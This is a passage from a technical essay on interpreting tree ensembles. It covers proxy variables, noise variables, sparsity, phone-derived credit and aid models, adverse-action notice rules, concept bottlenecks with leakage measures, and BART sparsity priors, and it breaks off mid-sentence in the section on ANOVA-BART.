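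Correlated variables also divide importance between them. A common score, relative influence, adds up how much the splits on a variable reduce the squared error. If a data set records area in both square metres and square feet, the two variables give identical splits and are likely to divide the score. With ten such copies, each might get a tenth of the score, and a variable with a much weaker effect could rank above all of them. Breiman's shuffling method has a similar problem because shuffling one copy leaves the others intact.

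### Adding noise variables on purpose

Irrelevant variables can even improve predictions. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) simulated 100 cases whose outcome was the sum of five variables plus noise. They then added as many as 250 variables of random numbers and fitted bagged trees, which are like a random forest except that every split considers all variables. They compared this method, which they call augmented bagging, with ordinary random forests that used only the five real variables.

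The result depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Effect of adding random variables |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Error kept falling, and was below that of the best random forest from about 25 added variables |
| 0.05 | Similar, but less dramatic |
| 0.09 | Error stopped falling at about 50 added variables, and stayed above that of the best forest |
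| 0.14 | Error fell until about 50 added variables, then rose |

These problems are very noisy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.14, even a perfect model would explain only 12% of the variance. When the signal was much stronger, adding purely random variables made the predictions worse, but adding noisy copies of the real variables could still help.

Mentch and Zhou also compared the methods on 14 real data sets, with extra noise added to the outcomes. Augmented bagging beat plain bagging on 12 of them. The two exceptions had the most variables, 468 and 1,142, and the researchers suspect that many of those variables were already noise.

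They attribute this to shrinkage. If 20% of the linear models in an ensemble include a variable with its estimated coefficient and the rest leave it out, the ensemble's average coefficient is 20% of the estimate. If the true coefficient is 1 and the estimate has a variance of 4, the full estimate has an expected squared error of 4, while the shrunken one has an error of $(1-0.2)^2 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.8$. With a variance of only 0.1, the same shrinkage would raise the error from 0.1 to about 0.64.

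Noise variables cause shrinkage by taking some of the splits that would otherwise go to the real variables. Considering only some of the variables at each split also causes shrinkage, which is one reason forests predict well on noisy data. The same setting lets proxies into the forest, so an analyst who tunes it for accuracy may make the forest less sparse.

This undermines a popular test of whether variables matter, which refits the model without them and checks whether it gets worse. Mentch and Zhou applied such a test to their random variables. These should have tested as significant about 5% of the time, but when there were many of them and the signal was weak, they did so nearly 30% of the time. The exact rate depends on the data and the test. Replacing the variables with new random ones, instead of dropping them, kept the rate close to 5%.

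### Why greedy trees can still predict well

With so many ways to pick the wrong variable, one might expect trees to fail when a data set has thousands of them. Syrgkanis and Zampetakis (2020), in *Estimation and Inference with Trees and Forests in High Dimensions*, show that they often don't. They study yes-or-no inputs and call a relation $m$ $r$-sparse if there is a set $R$ of $r$ variables and a function $h$ such that

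$$m(x) = h(x_R) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For shallow trees grown greedily on $n$ cases with $p$ recorded variables, they prove bounds on the squared error that are roughly as follows:

| Assumption | Bound, up to constants |
|---|---|
| No variable becomes more useful after splits on others | $r\,(\log p/n)^{1/(r+2)}$ |
| The same, and inputs are independent | $\sqrt{2^r \log p/n}$ |
| Every relevant variable always beats every irrelevant one by a clear margin | $2^r \log p \,\log n/n$ |

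The number of recorded variables, $p$, appears only as $\log p$. Going from 10 variables to 15,000 multiplies $\log p$ by about 4.2, so about four times as many cases make up for the increase, even though the number of possible pairs grows by a factor of 2.5 million.

Many real data sets lack the clear margin that the fastest rate requires. For example, if a data set includes the number of rooms as well as the area, a cut on rooms may reduce the error nearly as much as a cut on area. Good proxies also violate the assumption of independent inputs, because they are correlated with the variables they stand in for. That leaves only the slowest bound, $r\,(\log p/n)^{1/(r+2)}$, which allows correlated inputs.

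### Why a small error doesn't make a model readable

Syrgkanis and Zampetakis prove a similar result for forests of fully grown trees, assuming a clear margin. Their trees keep splitting until each leaf has two or three cases. Suppose five yes-or-no variables matter and a tree sorts 1,000 cases. Splitting on all five takes 31 splits and gives 32 groups. Leaves of two or three cases require about 400 groups, so the other 368 or so splits, 92% of the total, use irrelevant variables.

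Averaging many trees makes most of these splits cancel out in the predictions, but they are still in the forest. A number of trees proportional to $pn^2$ is enough for the theorem's guarantee. For 295 variables and 1,000 cases, $pn^2$ is 295 million. The theorem therefore doesn't require a readable model, though a practical forest would have far fewer trees.

The functional decomposition has the same problem. With independent inputs, the squared error of a model is the sum of the errors of its separate effects, so a low error limits the total size of the false effects but not their number. If the outcome has a variance of 1, an error of 0.01 could come from 10,000 false pair effects with a variance of 0.000001 each. None of them matters for prediction, but a reader who doesn't know which effects are false has to look at all 10,000 heatmaps or find a way to filter them.

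### Where greedy growing fails

A greedy tree can find a relevant variable only if a split on that variable alone reduces the error. Suppose the outcome is +1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both high or both low, and −1 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The average outcome is then 0 whether $x_1$ is high or low. The same is true for $x_2$, so neither looks better than noise. With 295 variables, a path of ten random splits includes at least one of the two only about 7% of the time. Once a path has split on one of them, the other becomes easy to find.

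Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, work out which relations cause this problem. They code each input as +1 or −1 and write the relation as a sum of products. Greedy trees can learn it if the products can be put in an order in which each one adds at most one new variable, a condition called the merged-staircase property:

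- $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has the property, because the last product adds only $x_3$.
- $x_1x_2$ doesn't, because it brings in two new variables at once.

If the property holds and the coefficients don't happen to cancel, a greedy tree needs a number of cases proportional to about $2^s \log p$, where $s$ is the number of relevant variables. If the property fails, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with $p$. Tan and colleagues show that random forests have the same limitation.

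The best possible tree needs only about $2^s \log p$ cases either way, so the data contain enough information, but the greedy search fails to find it. This supports Rudin's case for optimised trees, at least where the search is feasible. A computer can find two hidden variables among 15,000 by checking all 112 million pairs, but for three hidden variables there are 562 billion combinations.

All of these results assume independent inputs that are high half the time, which is unlikely in real data. If $x_1$ is high in 60% of cases, the average outcome is 0.2 for high $x_2$ and −0.2 for low $x_2$, which gives a greedy tree some signal to split on $x_2$. But the signal may be too weak. For the relation $\alpha x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the tree needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ cases, which is 10,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.01.

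### Nearly equal models with different variables

Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. This can happen when two variables give nearly the same gain at the top of the tree. Losing a few cases may reverse their order, and all later splits then divide different groups of cases. Such near-ties are more common when some variables are good proxies for others.

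Linear models have the same problem. Breiman considered linear models that use five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models usually have an error within 1% of the best one. With 295 variables to choose from, there are about 18 billion ways. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) shows that if the recorded variables all reflect the same hidden factors, several sets with no variable in common can predict about equally well.

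If slightly different data would have produced a different tree, a reader can still learn exactly how the existing tree predicts, but shouldn't conclude that its variables are the ones that matter. The judges in Colorado might have seen a different tree, possibly without District N, if a few cases had been missing.

Averaging makes predictions more stable, but only up to a point. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives an exact formula for the variance of a forest's prediction when the inputs are fixed but the outcomes and the algorithm's random choices vary. If single trees have variance $\sigma^2$ and two trees have covariance $C$, a forest of $B$ trees has variance

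$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\,C.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $C = 3$, a forest of 500 trees has a variance of about 3.01, and adding more trees cannot bring it below 3. The covariance remains partly because the trees use the same outcomes and partly because separately grown trees end up with similar rules. O'Connell proves that this similarity persists even when the trees share no cases. Curves drawn from a forest should therefore be more stable than the diagram of a single tree, but they will still change somewhat with the sample, however large the forest is.

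### Data that may not be sparse

So far the true relationship has depended on only a few variables. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) tests whether this holds for six well-known economic data sets. In its linear model, each coefficient is either exactly zero or drawn from a normal distribution, and the data determine both the share of nonzero coefficients and how strongly to shrink them. The method doesn't favour few or many variables in advance.

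| What the model predicts | Possible predictors | Observations | Share of predictors the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | Close to all |
| Excess return of the US stock market | 16 | 68 | Unclear |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
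| US court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | Close to all |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. The 23% for industrial production corresponds to 30 variables, but the data didn't show which 30 to include. Giannone and colleagues think this may be because many predictors carry similar information. The best predictions came from averaging over many models with different variables, which they see as a reason forests and boosting work well. Methods that return a clear short list often assume beforehand that the list is short.

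*Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) offers the explanation that economists choose predictors because theory or experience suggests they are useful. Many of these predictors then reflect the same few forces in the economy, and each carries a little of the signal.

The evidence is limited because the model is linear and its results depend on the assumed distribution of the nonzero coefficients, although simulations suggest that it usually recovers the right degree of sparsity. Giannone and colleagues note that it may not do so when a few relevant variables are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones. A combination of the irrelevant variables can then replace the relevant ones, and the model may look dense even when few variables matter. Proxies can therefore distort the results of this method as well as those of forests.

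Other tests give mixed results. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) develops two tests of sparsity for regressions with many control variables. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three of the paper's applications, one of which uses essentially the same crime data that looked sparse to Giannone and colleagues. But *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) finds signs in several economic data sets that a few variables matter individually, in addition to common factors that affect many variables.

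Sparsity also depends on how the data are coded. If rent depends on total floor area, a model can capture the relation with one curve when the data include that variable, but needs ten variables when they instead record the area of each of ten rooms. Such choices mattered in the crime data, where Kolesár and colleagues found that changing which redundant control variables they dropped moved the estimates of a sparse method by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors but made no difference to ordinary regression.

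A sparse model can still be useful when many variables affect the outcome. *Bad estimation, good prediction* argues that such a model may predict accurately and be easier to use because it needs measurements of only a few variables. But the variables it leaves out may matter just as much as those it keeps.

### The study with 18,113 signals

*Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict most of this. Li, Yan and colleagues predicted stock returns with boosted trees and wrote that these "are not 'black boxes' like many other machine learning methods". They started with 240 accounting variables and applied 76 transformations to each, such as changes and ratios, which gave 18,113 usable signals and about 164 million possible pairs of signals.

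Li and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 trees per model and left most other settings at LightGBM's defaults, which allow up to 31 leaves per tree. A model can therefore have up to 31,000 leaves, about as many as 500 full trees of depth six. Li and colleagues also refitted the model every year from 1987 to 2019, so there are 33 models to read.

Their claim relies on relative influence. Boosted trees return a ranking of all the signals, and the study gives this ranking as its example of the trees' interpretability. *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, no longer has the sentence about black boxes in its introduction, but still credits boosted trees with "good interpretability" for the same reason.

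That ranking places signals built from excise tax and minority interest (the share of a subsidiary that outside investors own) among the most important. It shows that the model found these signals useful, but not whether high excise taxes raise or lower the predicted return, at what level the prediction changes, or which other signals alter the effect. Excise taxes fall mainly on goods such as fuel, alcohol and tobacco, so these signals could just be proxies for certain industries. The ranking may also be unreliable, because up to 76 versions of the same accounting variable are candidates for each split.

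The study's other results suggest that the boosted trees didn't pick out the useful signals especially well. Li and colleagues compared them with a simpler method that ranks every signal by its own past performance, then bets on the top tenth and against the bottom tenth. With equal weight on each stock, the simpler method had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.60, compared with 1.02 for the boosted trees. It also uses many signals, about 3,600 at a time, but the rule that combines them is easy to understand.

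Boosted trees did much better with 94 signals from published research, reaching a Sharpe ratio of 2.35. Part of this advantage comes from hindsight, because investors in 1987 couldn't have known which signals researchers would later publish. The 94 inputs still form 4,371 possible pairs, but researchers at least had a reason to study each input.

A ranking of inputs also doesn't distinguish boosted trees from the neural networks Li and colleagues contrast them with, because Breiman's shuffling method can rank the inputs of both.

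## Alternative data: inputs without a plain meaning

The stock study used many accounting signals, but an accountant could look up what each one measured. With other data, even that isn't possible. Suppose one tree splits loan applicants at "income below 30,000" and another at "component 217 of an image embedding below 0.13". An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image or a text so that similar items get similar numbers. The two trees are equally easy to draw and follow, but a reader learns something about the applicants only from the one that uses income. Nobody knows what component 217 measures, and it may not measure any single thing.

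This problem is common with alternative data, which are collected for another purpose and reused for prediction. Examples include text, images, phone records and card transactions. These don't come as a table with one column per variable, so an analyst has to compute the columns.

### How phone calls become 5,500 variables

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, computed such a table from the records of a South American phone company. They had the time, length, location and other party of each call, but not what anyone said. Their method has three steps:

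1. List every event, such as a call, a text message or a move to another phone mast, together with its characteristics.
2. For each person, add up the events by characteristic, which gives series such as calls per hour of the day or minutes per contact.
3. Summarise each series with many statistics, including its average, spread, trend and repeating patterns, and compute correlations between pairs of series.

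Twelve series with 20 statistics each give 240 variables, and the 66 pairs of series add more. Björkegren and Grissen ended up with about 5,500 variables.

Card transactions can go through the same steps. For text, an older method called TF-IDF creates one variable per word, whose value is high when the word is frequent in one text and rare in the others. Embeddings are the usual alternative for text and images.

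Variables computed like this make an ensemble harder to read in three ways, which need different remedies:

- There are more of them. With 5,500 variables there are about 15 million possible pairs.
- They are more strongly correlated. The mean and the median length of a person's calls come from the same calls, so a tree can often use either.
- They may lose their meaning, as with component 217.

These problems can occur separately. A hospital may record 2,000 laboratory tests that doctors understand individually, and floor area in square feet is clear even if the data also include it in square metres. Fixing one problem can make another worse. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces correlated variables with uncorrelated mixtures of them, but each mixture may involve every original variable and so have no obvious name.

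Most phone variables keep some meaning. "Share of minutes spoken during the workday" is clear. "Strongest repeating period in the number of text messages" can be put into words, but few readers would know what to infer from it about a person.

### Phone records and credit

Björkegren and Grissen used their variables to predict which of 7,068 subscribers would fail to pay their bills after switching from prepaid to monthly plans. About 11% defaulted, so there were roughly seven variables for every default. One of their models was a random forest with 500 trees.

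The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows results for models fitted to earlier customers and tested on later ones.

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records (several models) | 0.51–0.57 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
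| Phone records, random forest | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone records, separate forests for each week | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The ordinary forest lost much of its advantage on later customers. Björkegren and Grissen think such models partly picked up events that affected everyone in a given week. They also found that the models relied heavily on repeating patterns in phone use, some of which were artefacts of the data. The weekly forests avoid part of this problem because each one compares only people who switched in the same week. Knowing what the variables meant was useful here, because an analyst can be suspicious of a variable only after understanding what it measures.

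Björkegren and Grissen computed only variables with an intuitive link to repayment, because they expected these links to be more stable and knew that lenders can be wary of black boxes. The forest still isn't readable. No single variable had a correlation above 0.16 with default, so the forest had to combine many weak signals. Each split considered about 74 randomly chosen variables, so any given variable was available at just over 1% of splits, and the forest had to use near-copies of that variable elsewhere.

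Applicants might learn even less than the analyst. Björkegren and Grissen suggest that, to protect privacy, lenders could receive a single number for the risk of default without the data on behaviour behind it. A lender then couldn't tell refused applicants which behaviour had counted against them.

### Phone records and aid in Togo

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts), but had no register of incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how boosted trees selected the recipients. The trees used between 857 and 1,042 phone variables and were trained on poverty estimates from a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers. The program had enough money for 29% of the people who registered.

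| Who gets the money | AUC | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the boosted trees rank as poorest | 0.70 | 53% |
| People in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 0.64 | 61% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 0.61 | 59% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 0.57 | 68% |

The ensemble was small compared with those in earlier sections. Aiken and colleagues tried settings of up to 100 trees with 20 leaves each, so the ensemble had at most 1,900 splits. They still call eligibility "a complex function of how the subscriber uses their phone".

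In the published counts of how often the trees split on each variable, the number and share of calls from each of Togo's 40 prefectures ranked among the highest. Predictions from a model with only these location variables had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey's poverty measure, compared with 0.41 for the full model. The government could therefore have said, fairly accurately, that selection depended largely on where people made their calls. That description of the whole model wouldn't have told any one person why they had missed out.

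The rule based on phone spending is much easier to explain, but it missed more poor people. Aiken and colleagues add that people might game it if the government used it repeatedly, since anyone can make fewer calls for a few months. Readability can be a disadvantage when people have a reason to change their inputs.

### Giving reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, consumers receive a notice that either contains the principal reasons or explains how to request them.

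Each of the three harms makes this duty harder to meet. A notice that component 217 was too low doesn't name a fact about the applicant. If ten near-copies of a variable share its effect, the same applicant may get different reasons from two equally accurate models. And if 1,000 variables each account for a thousandth of the shortfall, a notice that lists four of them explains 0.4% of it.

The duty still applies in December 2026, but there is now less federal guidance on how it applies to algorithms. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on refusals by complex algorithms. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the circular held lenders responsible for the notices even if another company supplied the model. The CFPB withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with a later circular on the sample forms for such notices, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn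 Guidance* page.

That didn't change the regulation itself. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, but the three main changes listed by Financial Services Perspectives (2026) concern indirect discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not the reasons for a refusal. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the amendments in October.

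*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Colorado will also require banks, from January 1, 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan. This should help applicants find errors in their income or payment history. It would help much less with 5,500 phone statistics or an unlabelled embedding, because a complete list of inputs doesn't explain how the model used them.

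Even a variable with a plain name may need further explanation. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant may understand "short rental history" without knowing that the variable mostly identifies members of a particular group.

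### Scoring images against named phrases

One remedy for lost meaning is to compute variables with names before growing any trees. The image model of Bénard and colleagues does this, using a design called a concept bottleneck. The classifier sees only scores for named concepts, and never the image itself. Their version, the Hoeffding concept bottleneck model, works as follows:

1. CLIP, a neural network trained on images and text, turns the image and each phrase into embeddings of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is higher when the phrase fits the image better.
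2. The algorithm rescales each phrase's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the training images. Raw scores often lie between about 0.1 and 0.3, in which case a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.75.
3. For each class of image, the algorithm uses TreeHFD to reduce boosted trees to a few curves, one per phrase, as described earlier. It usually requires each curve to only rise or only fall.

Most earlier concept models multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. Bénard and colleagues compared their curves with a sparse linear model of this kind, using the same phrases and the same average number of phrases per class. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, with equal weight on every class:

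| Images | Classes | Linear, 3 phrases | Curves, 3 phrases | Linear, 5 phrases | Curves, 5 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 54.2 | 69.2 | 57.5 | 67.7 |
| xView (overhead) | 3 | 68.9 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 94.2 |
| EuroSAT (overhead) | 10 | 74.2 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| RESISC (overhead) | 45 | 67.3 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 29.4 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 40.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 27.5 | 55.4 | 41.2 | 60.5 |

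The curves help most when there are few phrases. With ten per class, the two methods are closer, and the linear model is slightly ahead on RESISC and CUB. Bénard and colleagues attribute the CUB result to the small number of images, about 30 per class, which favours simpler models.

The curves may do well because of their shape. In the model for highways, the curve for a phrase such as "markings and lanes for traffic" is nearly flat at low scores, rises steeply around a threshold and is nearly flat again at high scores. A straight line fits this poorly, so a linear model may need extra phrases to make up for the error.

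Each class's score is a sum of curves, so sufficient reasons are also easy to compute. For one highway image, seven phrases affect the highway score, and four of them are a sufficient reason for the prediction. On average, about half of the selected phrases are enough. The whole model is still hard to read, because 1,000 classes with ten phrases each have 10,000 curves.

Bénard and colleagues also used the method to imitate a neural network that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats in overhead images. They wrote 73 phrases about the objects and their surroundings. With three phrases per class, the curves gave the same class as the network for 88% of the objects, compared with 48% for the linear version. With ten phrases per class, agreement rose to 93% for the curves and 88% for the linear version. Even then, the curves left 20% to 27% of the variance in the network's scores unexplained, and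 they don't explain how the network located the objects.

Some cars in these images are only a few pixels wide. One phrase that helped identify such a car was "white blurry shape on darker background", which is easy to understand but wouldn't convince many people that the object is a car. More importantly, the curves show only how the model combines the scores. The scores come from CLIP, which nobody can read in the same way.

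### When a score carries more than its name

Information leakage occurs when the score for a phrase contains information beyond the phrase's meaning, which a reader of the curves would not expect. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified people as male or female and encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Training can produce such scores because it rewards any information that improves the final prediction, whether or not that information belongs to the named concept.

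Leakage can occur even when a score identifies its concept perfectly. Suppose a model uses photos to predict whether a flat is expensive, half of all flats are expensive, and half of each group have a balcony. Whether a flat has a balcony then tells us nothing about its price. But the balcony score might take these values:

| | Cheap | Expensive |
|---|---|---|
| No balcony | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Balcony | 0.8 | 0.9 |

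A cut at 0.5 identifies every balcony correctly. A tree that also cuts at 0.15 and 0.85 identifies every expensive flat as well, but its curve would still be labelled "balcony". Requiring the curve to rise only partly prevents this. The best rising curve gives the flats at 0.2 and 0.8 the same value, but it can still separate those at 0.1 and 0.9 from the rest.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a measure for this kind of leakage, which *CBM-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark, also uses. If $c_i$ is the score, $c_i^*$ the true value of the concept and $y$ the class, the measure is

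$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c_i,y) - I(c_i^*,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and $I$ is how much knowing the score or the true concept reduces it. In the example, the score removes all uncertainty about the price and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

A low leakage value doesn't prove that the concepts explain the predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage (0.0017) in one type of model because that model predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let additional information bypass the concepts, and that removing this leakage can substantially reduce accuracy.

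A score can also carry information about another concept. Linear models are especially likely to use such scores because they can combine the scores of correlated phrases to approximate a curve. On the EuroSAT images, a linear model raised the probability of "sea and lake" when the score for "streetlights and road signs" was high.

To test this, Bénard and colleagues added irrelevant concepts whose scores were made from the real scores and noise. With five phrases per class, 42% to 78% of the phrases the linear model selected were irrelevant, depending on the data set. For the curves, the share was at most 4%, except on CUB, where it was 24%. The method therefore deals fairly well with information from other concepts on the list, but Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that scores can still carry information that no listed concept describes.

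### Variables written by language models

In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), language models write short programs that compute variables for tree models, each with a description in plain English. For a model that detects AI-generated text, two of the three most important variables were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside parentheses. Anyone can check that a program matches its description, which isn't possible with a CLIP score. But curly quotation marks may depend more on the software used to format a text than on who wrote it, so even an exactly defined variable can be a proxy.

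*Rule Forest* (2025) uses a language model to write yes-or-no questions about company founders' profiles and to answer them from the text. Every question has an equal vote in the prediction, so the method works like an ensemble of one-split trees, and a reader only has to count the answers. The uncertainty is now in whether the language model answered each question correctly.

Named variables may still leave out useful information. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared categories created by a language model with embeddings and TF-IDF on data from Kickstarter, Amazon Books and Stack Overflow. Combining all three gave better predictions than any smaller combination, although the named categories dominated the importance rankings. Those rankings may understate the embeddings' contribution, because embeddings can spread their information over hundreds of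 components.

### Inputs that make short rules possible

The right variables can also make a model shorter. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, point out that a small set of ordinary threshold rules predicts well only if the inputs are expressive enough. Their example is diabetes and body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. An index of 30 corresponds to 77 kg at a height of 1.60 m and 97 kg at 1.80 m, so a tree given only height and weight needs a different weight threshold for each range of heights, while a tree given the index needs only one split.

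Their method can find such combinations by itself. It allows conditions on weighted sums of a few variables, and after taking logarithms a ratio becomes a sum:

$$\frac{\text{weight}}{\text{height}^2} \ge 30 \quad\text{is the same as}\quad \log(\text{weight}) - 2\log(\text{height}) \ge \log 30.$$

The algorithm adds one rule at a time, as in boosting, and limits how many variables each sum contains. On 14 prediction tasks, the resulting models were simpler than those of competing methods and had similar or better accuracy.

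Complexity here means the number of rules, plus the number of conditions and the number of variables in those conditions. One rule with the body mass condition therefore counts as 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while one rule with separate thresholds for height and weight counts as 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Behzadimanesh and colleagues concede that this mostly measures how much memory the model uses, and that sums are harder to work out mentally than thresholds.

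Shorter rules can also reintroduce quantities without a plain meaning. Doctors know weight divided by squared height as body mass index. But in a model that identifies a species of iris, the same method produced the condition that 0.86 times the petal length minus the sepal width is at least −0.5. A reader can check this for any flower with a ruler, but the quantity has no name, and it isn't clear what property of the plant it measures.

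## Assumptions imposed before fitting

A tree given the body mass index needs only one split because someone has already worked out how weight and height combine. Analysts can also build such knowledge into the model itself by making an assumption about the form of the relation before fitting, for example that only a few variables matter or that a larger flat never rents for less. Prior structure is an assumption of this kind.

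Assumptions can make a model easier to read in different ways. A depth-two rent model with ten variables could have ten curves and 45 heatmaps. If the model may use only three of the variables, it has at most three curves and three heatmaps. If the curve for area can only rise, a reader only has to check where it rises and how steeply. If theory determines how the trees group the cases, an expert can judge whether the groups make sense.

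A model can't show a pattern that its construction rules out, so a false assumption can produce a picture that is clear but wrong.

### Sparsity

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees, as boosting does. But the analyst first gives every possible ensemble a probability, called the prior, which the data then update. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Nobody can list all the ensembles, so an algorithm draws a sample of them:

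1. It starts with a fixed number of trees, often 200, each with a single leaf.
2. It takes one tree and computes the residuals that the other trees leave.
3. It proposes a small random change to this tree, such as adding or removing a split. It is more likely to accept the change if the new tree fits the residuals better and has a higher prior probability.
4. It draws new leaf values, moves on to the next tree, and repeats the whole round thousands of times.

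Each round yields a complete ensemble, and BART averages the predictions of the later rounds. The usual prior keeps the trees small by making a leaf at depth $d$ split again with probability $0.95/(1+d)^2$, which is 95% at the root, 24% one level down and 11% two levels down. But 1,000 saved rounds of 200 trees still make 200,000 trees, too many for anyone to read one by one.

The usual prior also gives every variable the same probability of being chosen at each split. When only three of 295 variables matter, 99% of the proposed splits use an irrelevant one. The algorithm rejects most of these but accepts some, because a split that barely changes the predictions does little harm to the fit. According to *The art of BART* (2020), conventional tree priors need changes for data in which only a few of many variables matter.

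In 2018 the statistician Antonio Linero proposed treating the split probabilities as unknown too. Let $s_k$ be the probability that a split uses variable $k$, and $c_k$ the number of splits that currently use it. With $p$ variables, the prior and its update, as given in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026), are

$$s \sim \text{Dirichlet}\left(\tfrac{\theta}{p},\dots,\tfrac{\theta}{p}\right), \qquad s \mid \text{trees} \sim \text{Dirichlet}\left(\tfrac{\theta}{p}+c_1,\dots,\tfrac{\theta}{p}+c_p\right).$$

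A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of probabilities that add to 1. When its parameters are far below 1, a few variables usually get nearly all the probability. *ShrinkageTrees* (2026) notes that a smaller $\theta$ makes the ensemble sparser.

The update makes the trees more likely to split on variables they already use. If $\theta$ is 1 and 60 of 200 splits use area, the next proposed split has about a 30% chance of using area and about a 1 in 59,000 chance of using any particular unused variable. If all variables were equally likely, both chances would be 1 in 295.

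*Bayesian Regression Tree Ensembles that Adapt to Smoothness and Sparsity* (2017) gives a formula for how many variables an ensemble with $B$ splits uses under this prior. If many variables are available, the number is roughly 1 plus a Poisson random number with mean

$$\theta\sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\frac{1}{\theta+i}.$$

For $\theta = 1$ and 200 splits, the mean number of variables beyond the first is 4.9, so the ensemble uses about six of the 295 variables on average. With equal probabilities, it would use about 145, and the number of possible pairs would rise from 15 to 10,440. These figures describe only the prior, and the fitted ensemble can use more variables if the extra ones clearly improve the fit.

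*Posterior Concentration for Bayesian Regression Trees and Forests* (Ročková and van der Pas, 2017) studies a "spike-and-tree" prior, which restricts the splits to a selected set of variables. It proves that if the relation depends on $q$ variables and has no jumps or infinitely steep parts, the squared error shrinks about as fast as $n^{-2/(q+2)}$, even with more variables than cases. With three relevant variables, halving the squared error takes about 5.7 times as many cases, however many variables the data set contains. With 295 relevant variables, it would take more than $10^{44}$ times as many. The proof concerns the exact posterior, though, and doesn't guarantee that a sampling algorithm gets close to it in reasonable time.

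A sparse result can be misleading when several variables are proxies for one another. *Variable Selection Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2021) describes a common rule that keeps a variable if at least half of the sampled ensembles use it. Suppose a data set on rents contains three near-copies of floor area. The sparsity prior favours ensembles that use just one of them, so each copy might appear in a third of the ensembles. The rule would then drop all three, and a reader would conclude that size has no effect on rents.

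An analyst can test the sparsity assumption by fitting BART with equal split probabilities to the same cases and comparing the two models' errors on new cases. If the sparse model is clearly worse, it has left out variables that help predict the outcome. If it does equally well, its short list of variables is good enough for prediction, but other lists may be just as good. The analyst could detect the problem with floor area by counting how many ensembles use *at least one* of a group of correlated variables.

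### A prior on the effects themselves

Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, apply the prior to the effects in the functional decomposition. In their method, ANOVA-BART, every tree belongs to one main effect or one interaction. It splits once on each variable in that set $S$, with the same question for all cases at a given depth:

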